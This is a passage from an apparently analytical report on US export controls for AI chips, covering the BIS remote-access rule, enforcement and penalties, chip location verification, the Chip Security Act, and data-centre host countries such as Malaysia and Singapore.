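| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence under its exemption for small orders. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on 759 H100s would take nearly five years. The limit is less severe for an efficient developer such as DeepSeek, which reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, an amount 759 chips could supply in five months. But V3 dates from 2024, and a company that wants to match the best models of late 2026 needs far more computing power.

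A customer could avoid a limit on single buildings by renting a little capacity in several buildings, so BIS also counts "linked data centres", which share computing resources and workloads "as a unified whole".

The new rule keeps the EAR's usual knowledge standard but requires sellers to find out more. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the seller must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

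The obligation continues after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if the hardware stays where it is. The operator then needs a licence, so it can break American law by signing a new customer without one. A seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this rule in advance.

Operators that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. Those that miss the deadline risk restrictions on future purchases. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. An operator whose chips and customers have not changed since 2025 may not have transferred anything.

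One exception covers recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees. The chips must be used only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exception protects much of the ordinary business of TikTok and Chinese online shops, but the same chips could also be used to train a chatbot at night.

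The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive these chips without a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, but they are still subject to the limit on remote access. For example, Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company.

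### One customer and two linked sites

Suppose a Singaporean company runs one data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and another in Osaka, Japan. A Chinese company rents 450 H100s in Johor and 400 in Osaka. Its share is 7.1 million TPP in Johor and 6.3 million in Osaka. Each is within the limit, and together they total 13.4 million.

If the customer runs a shopping assistant in Johor and an unrelated translation service in Osaka, on separate systems, the sites are probably not linked and the data-centre limit does not apply. If the operator's software treats the two sites as one pool, they are linked and the customer is over the limit. The operator has until February to get a licence or take away at least 91 of the chips.

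The operator then orders 100 more H100s for Osaka. The supplier asks who rents the existing ones and learns about the pool. Because it now knows about the pool, it needs a licence to ship the new chips. If the operator refuses to answer, the supplier can't safely ship them. An order for Johor would need a licence whatever the supplier knew, because the operator is not American and Malaysia is one of the five countries.

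Suppose the customer uses all 850 chips to rank videos. The exception applies once the supplier has reported the arrangement. A year later, the customer moves 50 of the chips to a program that generates videos. The data centre no longer provides computing power only for recommendations, so the exception appears to lapse for the whole arrangement, even though 50 chips alone would be far below the limit.

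### Where the rule is weak

A Chinese customer can conceal its identity by renting chips through an intermediary. The rule covers such access, and according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train models for a restricted company. But an operator may see only a Singaporean start-up with local directors, owned through a company in a country that does not publish shareholders' names. The US government took about two years to go from investigating Megaspeed to blacklisting it, and a data centre's sales staff have neither the time nor the legal powers that officials had. The rule does not cover a start-up that has actually moved its headquarters out of China and has no Chinese parent.

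A Chinese company could also split its work by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because connecting the sites closely enough would probably make them count as linked. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copies and answer different users. The rule should therefore hinder training more than everyday use. That fits its stated aim of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, but they could still serve many foreign customers.

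BIS depends heavily on records kept by the operators, who earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. The chips stay in the data centre whoever is using them, so an inspector who confirms they are there still doesn't know who the users are. An operator can also reassign a thousand chips to another customer in minutes, without a shipment or customs form. Large training runs are harder to conceal because they last for weeks and produce large payments. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips also has a strong reason to keep accurate records.

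Data centres inside the United States are a further gap. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company that rents a chip installed in Virginia seems to fall outside the new limit, although the older rules on weapons and military intelligence still apply.

### Would customers turn to Chinese suppliers?

The commercial objection is that Chinese companies will switch to Chinese chips and cloud providers. Alibaba and Huawei already run data centres in Southeast Asia. If a Malaysian operator has to investigate its customers' shareholders to buy from Nvidia, a supplier that doesn't require this becomes more attractive. Huawei would gain the revenue, and American officials would know less about what Chinese developers were doing.

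Such a shift would probably be slow, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips for customers at home. BIS also warned in May 2025 guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq. This may deter foreign operators that also buy American hardware. The objection becomes stronger over several years, because Chinese output will grow and the customers will already have moved their software.

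Renting also leaves the United States with more control than a sale does, because an operator can cut off a tenant within an hour, while a chip delivered to Shanghai keeps working for years. Yet BIS has approved large sales of H200-class chips to Alibaba in China, and since November Alibaba has needed a licence to rent 800 H100s in Osaka. The two policies are hard to defend together, because the main argument for the sales, that Chinese developers should keep using American technology, also applies to rentals.

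### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's authority to regulate renting chips is uncertain because the 2018 export control law lists exports, reexports and transfers, but not remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add it. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

The bill would let BIS regulate chip rentals directly, though BIS would still decide which chips, customers and quantities needed a licence. Its main effect would be to make the November rule easier to defend in court. BIS now has to describe a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware that has not moved, and a company facing a penalty could challenge that. Under the bill, BIS would no longer have to explain what an operator had transferred when its chips and customers had stayed the same. It could also extend the rule's limit to data centres in the United States.

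A statute would not make it easier to find out who a customer is. It would also leave BIS free to relax the rule, because the bill gives the agency a power but does not require the agency to use it. Like the other chip bills, the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January.

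## Catching violations: inspections, penalties and chip location checks

The EAR cover a server in Malaysia whether or not American officials know where it is. To enforce the rules, BIS has to find out that the server has left the country, identify who sent it, and punish the sender heavily enough to deter others. Its penalties have grown, but it inspects few shipments and often takes years to finish a case. Congress is now close to requiring a way to check where exported AI chips are.

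### From a suspicion to an inspection

An investigation may start with a tip from a rival or a former employee, or with an odd pattern in shipping records. The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, began when the Commerce Department's monitoring systems detected suspicious activity, according to Business Today. Officials requested Nvidia's sales records, then inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive.

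This was an end-use check after delivery. BIS can also make one before it grants a licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes the routine. An analyst picks a risky shipment, and BIS arranges a visit with the American embassy and the host government. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence. The analyst has five days to record the result and recommend a rating, which a supervisor must approve.

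BIS rates a check "favourable" if the buyer has the goods and is using them as agreed, "unfavourable" if something is wrong, and "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 544 were favourable, 94 unverified and 38 unfavourable.

If a check can't verify a buyer, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Sellers can then no longer use licence exceptions and need a signed statement from the buyer for every shipment, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts proceedings to move the buyer to the Entity List. This deadline, introduced in October 2022, gives governments such as China's a reason to cooperate, because refusing hurts their own companies.

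### Few inspectors and old software

In February 2026, BIS had only 11 export control officers overseas, according to Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that held a hearing on enforcement that month. Dozens of countries had no assigned officer, according to an amendment that the House Rules Committee posted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Officers based abroad did about 88 percent of them. If there were 11 officers all year, they averaged nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week. The checks covered every kind of controlled product.

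Funding has since risen. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) implies that the agency's funding totaled $191 million in fiscal 2025. The later totals below come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The enforcement unit's figures come from congressional testimony by Peters (2026), who runs the unit, and by Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

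| Fiscal year | BIS as a whole | Enforcement unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million |

The 2027 request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 posts to 669 and raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Five months earlier, Kamlager-Dove had put the number overseas at 11, and the figure of 25 may include posts that BIS had not yet filled. Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

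More staff would not solve every problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 post-delivery checks that BIS had ordered in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and for most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but analysts had not submitted the results for approval. In 13 cases BIS had therefore failed to put a suspect Chinese party on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the agency's software cannot alert anyone to an overdue check.

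BIS checked 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. This share overstates the weakness of enforcement, because most of the exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. It is also a poor measure of how often smuggled AI chips are checked, because their declared destination is usually somewhere else.

How BIS chooses which shipments to check is a more serious weakness, because it has so few inspectors that it loses a lot by sending them to the wrong warehouse. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand in spreadsheets, with no common method. One analyst looked at transactions from the previous year, while another went back five years.

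BIS has also been slow to act on what it learns. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July letter that the agency had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited a Reuters report that it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

### Settlements and prosecutions

If the evidence of a violation is sound, BIS can send a warning letter, seek a civil penalty or bring in the Justice Department. A civil case is easier because BIS does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law, whereas prosecutors must show that a criminal defendant broke it wilfully. In fiscal 2025 BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil cases, and its investigations led to 65 convictions.

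Those cases produced almost $279 million: $108 million in civil penalties, $84 million in criminal fines, $82 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Much of this had nothing to do with chips. Those convicted include people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, accounts for most of the civil total. It agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million for supplying software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS says those organisations' work was critical to China's nuclear weapons programme. Penalties in the other 52 civil cases averaged about $250,000.

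In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Peters called this the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the goods, so the equipment was worth about $126 million. The fine equals a little over three days of the company's revenue, which is about $28 billion a year.

BIS fines companies less if they report their own violations. The German manufacturer Bosch disclosed that it had sold Huawei $72.4 million of sensors and software, and BIS fined it $36 million, half the value of the sales. BIS needs such disclosures because its inspectors would rarely find these sales, but the discounts also make the usual penalty much smaller than the maximum.

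For AI chips, the government has relied more on prosecution. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, Business Today reports. The defendants have been charged but not necessarily convicted, and several of the cases have yet to reach trial.

Investigations are slow. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus in the two years the auditors studied and had closed only seven. A case generally takes four to five years, and the government has five years from the violation to act, so BIS may run out of time if it discovers a sale two years late. Peters has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq. That would keep some old cases from expiring, but most of the chips' useful life would be over by the time such a case ended.

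### When does a fine deter?

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters considers this too low and compares it with the $1.2 million penalty the government can impose for an illegal arms export. But for any shipment worth more than $600,000, such as a few AI servers, the maximum is already above $1.2 million.

An illustrative example shows how much depends on the chance of being caught. A trader buys $10 million of servers and resells them in China for $15 million to $20 million, a gain of 50 to 100 percent of the goods' value. A trader who is caught pays a fine of $20 million but keeps the proceeds. On average, the fine wipes out the profit only if:

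chance of being caught > gain ÷ fine

To deter a violation that would gain $5 million, the chance of being fined must exceed 25 percent, and for a gain of $10 million it must exceed 50 percent. Raising the fine to four times the transaction's value would halve both thresholds.

With seizure, the trader loses the servers, or the money from selling them, on top of any fine. The chance of being caught needed to deter the trader is then the gain divided by the sum of the gain, the value of the goods and the fine.

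| Penalty | Required chance if the gain is 50 percent | Required chance if the gain is 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the value | 25% | 50% |
| Fine of four times the value | 12.5% | 25% |
| Seizure alone | 33% | 50% |
| Seizure and a fine of twice the value | 14% | 25% |

Adding seizure to the current maximum fine deters violations about as much as doubling the fine. Seizure also works against a front company that has no money to pay a fine. BIS made 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, counting all kinds of goods.

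Real fines deter less than the example suggests, because BIS often settles for less than the maximum. If the fine were half the value of the goods, as in Bosch's case, a smuggler with a 50 percent gain would break even if caught every time. If about a quarter of smuggling is detected, as Epoch AI centrally assumes, even the maximum fine would only just offset the smaller gain on average.

A trader can pass a fine on to a shell company or recover it from the next sale, but cannot do that with a prison sentence. Export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and BIS's 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 brought 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of 41 months per conviction. The risk of prison probably matters more than any fine to someone who lives in the United States or travels there. It matters much less to a broker in a country that will not hand over suspects.

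### What sellers must check

Sellers are better placed than BIS to notice odd orders, and the law requires them to look for them. BIS expects them to check the buyer's headquarters and remote users, and to watch for warning signs such as an address that doesn't fit the business or a site without enough electricity for the order. A seller that deliberately avoids the facts can't plead ignorance, because BIS treats it as having known them.

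The seller has mixed incentives to check where its chips go. It earns the same from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Johor. A thorough check takes time, may lose the order, and may turn up a fact that makes the sale illegal. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Warren accused Jensen Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

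According to The Korea Times, Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list because some inspections of shipments had been blocked. It did so a month after investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia may have acted on its own concerns, but the government's interest gave it a strong reason to act quickly.

An established manufacturer does have a lot to lose. If it makes a 30 percent profit on a sale, a 15 percent chance of a penalty of twice the sale's value cancels that profit on average. It also risks damaging its reputation and prompting tighter laws, as Nvidia has found.

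Smaller firms may not know what BIS expects of them. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that the agency is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, also published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that official training has slowed. BIS answered 35,516 enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, but the increase may only mean that the rules confuse more people.

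### Finding a chip by signal delay

Inspections would be easier if inspectors knew which chips had moved. Most proposals for locating chips rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is of little use because the signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake.

A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go both ways, so:

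greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A radio link could carry the signal about 50% faster, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is too far, at almost 2,000 kilometres.

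A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion, indirect cable routes and routers all add delay. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. The method can therefore show that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. To confirm that a chip is somewhere else, officials would need a quick reply to another server near the suspected location. Someone hiding a chip can delay its replies but can't make them travel faster than light.

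The method is weaker near China's borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from Chinese territory, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it is not in China.

The check also depends on secure hardware, because if someone could copy a chip's secret key, another device could answer for it. The landmark servers have to be where their operators say they are, and officials have to trust those operators. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) report that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the method works against a smuggler with physical access to the chip.

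The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the chip offline so that it sends no answer. Chips also stop answering when they break down or sit in storage, but if 400 of a customer's 1,000 chips stopped in the same month, BIS would have a good reason to visit. BIS would still need inspectors, but it could use location checks to decide where to send them. The checks would not help with Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

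### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn this idea into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). It is one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the defence bill.

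An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have directed the Commerce Department to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". According to Eastland, the version now before Congress would have the department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, lists site inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip as ways companies could comply.

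Some of these options are much easier to evade than others. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly lied to the company and prepared fake servers for inspectors, so another sworn statement would probably not have stopped them. Signals are the hardest option to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that they were also the cheapest. The law's effect will depend on whether the department lets companies choose paperwork instead.

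The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives assured him in private that they could meet the requirements, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia also considers the known diversion of American chips insignificant. In October the company called it "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power.

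Nvidia's own products have weakened the technical objection. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia sells this as part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data centres monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

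Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses. A law would apply to Nvidia's competitors too, and Nvidia could not drop the requirement once political attention faded.

### China's complaint about back doors

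Beijing treats the same technology as a threat. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, cited American proposals for tracking chips, and asked whether the H20 contained a back door, a hidden way to access or control a system. The regulator published no evidence of one. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door and argued that any back door or "kill switch" would be a security flaw because hackers could use it too.

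The H20 was an odd target for the accusation because Nvidia had designed it for lawful sale in China, so a location check there would not have revealed a violation. The accusation still helped Beijing by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

Supporters of the bill reply that a location check needs no back door. The chip only signs and returns a number, and the server can estimate the chip's distance without seeing the owner's data. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build such a check without endangering customers' information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, adds that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went. Buyers in third countries could then get more chips in return for the checks.

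The supporters are right on the narrow technical point. Trust is a harder problem, because a customer in Shanghai or Riyadh can't easily confirm that a chip does only what its manufacturer says, and Nvidia can change its software later. Independent testing of the design would help reassure most buyers, though probably not the Chinese government.

The bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster wants to propose next year that each advanced processor be required to verify a licence before it connects, Infobae reports. That requirement would make smuggled chips far less useful, but it would also come close to the remote control that Nvidia has promised its chips do not have.

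## Countries that host data centres: Southeast Asia, the Gulf and others

American officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) only if the host government lets them in. These governments have their own reasons to want the chips, because data centres bring in foreign money and local companies and universities want computing power that they don't have to rent from abroad.

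### Why the data centres are there

A trained model can serve users thousands of kilometres away, so cloud companies have a fairly free choice of where to build. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says they build where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer incentives, and that such places aren't always reliable American partners. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore is short of land but has the region's banks and head offices. Brazil has plenty of electricity. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and large state funds, and both want industries that will outlast oil.

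Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia concern Washington because they have been hubs for chips bound for China and for computing power rented to Chinese labs, said Ryan Fedasiuk of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. According to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

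Earlier American restrictions may have pushed some chip smuggling into Southeast Asia. In 2023 BIS began requiring licences for chips bound for the Gulf and Central Asia, partly because it feared diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would move the smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

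### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy as many AI chips as they liked. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, remained barred from buying them. Almost all other countries were in the middle tier and faced quotas.

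A company in a middle-tier country could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and outside any quota. Larger orders counted towards a national limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

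Operators that met American security standards could obtain much more. An approved company based in the middle tier could buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. An approved cloud company from the United States or a close ally could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25 percent across the whole tier. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

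These percentages favoured the largest companies. An American cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have installed 140,000 of them in Malaysia. Malaysian companies without approval would have shared 50,000, not counting small orders.

The exemption for small orders was also easy to abuse, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. If a smuggler set up 30 shell companies and each ordered 1,700 H100s, together they would get 51,000 in a year, more than the national limit for three years, without applying for a licence. Carnegie proposed reducing the exemption to about 300 H100s.

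### Allies that missed the top tier

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), they were the eleven formerly communist countries that have joined since 2004, along with Portugal, Luxembourg, Austria, Greece, Malta and Cyprus. India, Israel and Switzerland were also in this tier. PISM, a Polish research institute, wrote in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the selection was hard to explain by the official criteria, which were strong export controls and policies close to Washington's.

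On the day the rule came out, two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*). The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned that the rule would create artificial divisions in the EU's single market, where goods are supposed to move freely (Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*).

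Poland, which buys more American arms than most allies and hosts American troops, reacted most strongly to the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) reports that President Andrzej Duda thought the decision would harm Poland, the digital ministry complained that nobody had consulted it, and the founder of a Polish AI company suggested the decision might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

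The quota would have done little immediate damage. It was three times the 16,000 chips that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and PISM expected only minor short-term effects on Poland. Planning was a more serious problem. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister, pointed out that public bodies had to plan purchases for several years while a new American administration might change which countries faced limits, which it did within four months.

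### Repeal and replacement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. On 13 May, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. For those 18 months, most buyers in Southeast Asia faced neither a quota nor a licence requirement. Reuters reports that this gap allowed data centres to multiply in places such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

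The Trump administration has since dealt with countries one at a time. It negotiated with the Gulf states, required licences for five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion, and exempted American-owned companies there. The table compares the two systems for an order of several thousand H100s. The November limit on serving Chinese companies remotely applies to every buyer in the table.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
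|---|---|---|
| Polish company | Counts towards the national quota, unless the company is approved | No licence |
| Brazilian or Malaysian company | Counts towards the national quota, unless the company is approved | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Up to 7 percent of its computing power, if approved | No licence, but its supplier reports monthly |
| Company in the UAE | Counts towards the national quota, unless the company is approved | No licence if BIS has approved every party; otherwise a licence, with a presumption of approval |
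| Saudi company | Counts towards the national quota, unless the company is approved | Licence, with a presumption of approval |

The licensing presumptions come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In principle, a company in Riyadh now has a better chance of getting a licence than one in Singapore, although exports to the Gulf required licences three years before exports to Singapore did.

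When BIS reviews an application from one of the five countries, it considers how well the government's export controls work and how much the government cooperates. BIS can also downgrade a country's general standing in the American export system if the country tolerates evasion, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). A downgrade would make it harder for the country to buy many American goods besides chips.

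Carnegie warned in 2025 that negotiating separate deals would overwhelm American officials, who had already spent months on one between Microsoft and an Emirati company. The Gulf negotiations partly support this, but the quotas would have needed a lot of staff too, because officials would have had to approve operators and count chips in more than a hundred countries.

### Malaysia

American pressure on Malaysia increased in mid-2025. In July the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. That month Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips. It still required no licence to import them, and data centres did not have to disclose their users.

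According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could power about 500,000 H100s if it were used for nothing else, which is unlikely because data centres also run ordinary websites and business software.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the AI chips they import. The chip requirement would cover only chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The digital ministry is drafting a wider law on data centres and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027. Operators of large sites rented by Chinese customers, whether American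 or not, will face the February licence deadline before then.

Electricity records could help inspectors choose which sites to check. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site with 10,000 declared H100s should draw around 14 megawatts when busy. If it never draws more than 3 megawatts, the chips may be idle or may have been moved elsewhere. But Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), argues that nobody can count chips from power use alone. Johari also did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers.

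Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the companies that BIS blacklisted that month. It was slower to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Johari said on 12 November that he could not see which law the company had broken if it had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry said the next day that it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported the chips.

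Share prices fell before the government could respond. YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week of 10 November, as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed. After the American rule came out the following week, shares in the data-centre builders MN Holdings and Critical Holdings each fell by nearly 20 percent in a day.

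The cost to the whole economy looks much smaller. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, where data centres are disrupted for six months and owners postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction (*Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, The Straits Times). The government expected growth of about 5 percent in 2026.

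Delay is the more immediate problem. Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects have begun operating. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*) that he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, because lenders wait if a borrower can't say when the chips will arrive. An analyst quoted in NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* said an earlier American chip rule had delayed the award of Malaysian projects by six to seven months.

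### Singapore

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the large majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A multinational may order through its Singapore office and have a Taiwanese factory ship the servers directly to a data centre elsewhere. Nvidia records sales by invoice address, so it counts such an order as a sale to Singapore. Nvidia has given its investors much the same explanation.

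The gap makes smuggling harder to detect, though it is not evidence of smuggling. The buyer and the invoice are in Singapore, but another country's customs service handles the goods, so neither government sees the whole transaction unless they exchange records.

Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against companies that use the country to evade them or that break its own laws. For example, it has charged three men with deceiving server suppliers. Wong also said officials know how data centres in Singapore use their chips and will help American inspectors check.

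Singaporean authorities said on 12 November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to hold further talks on arrangements for trusted local users to keep their access, but did not agree on an exemption.

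Wong thinks Singapore can absorb the loss of some transit trade and is more concerned about local companies. Hendrichs expects the rule to affect traders who buy servers in Singapore and ship them on, as well as telephone companies and research institutes that want to own their chips. Companies that rent chips from an American cloud provider will be less affected.

### Thailand and Indonesia

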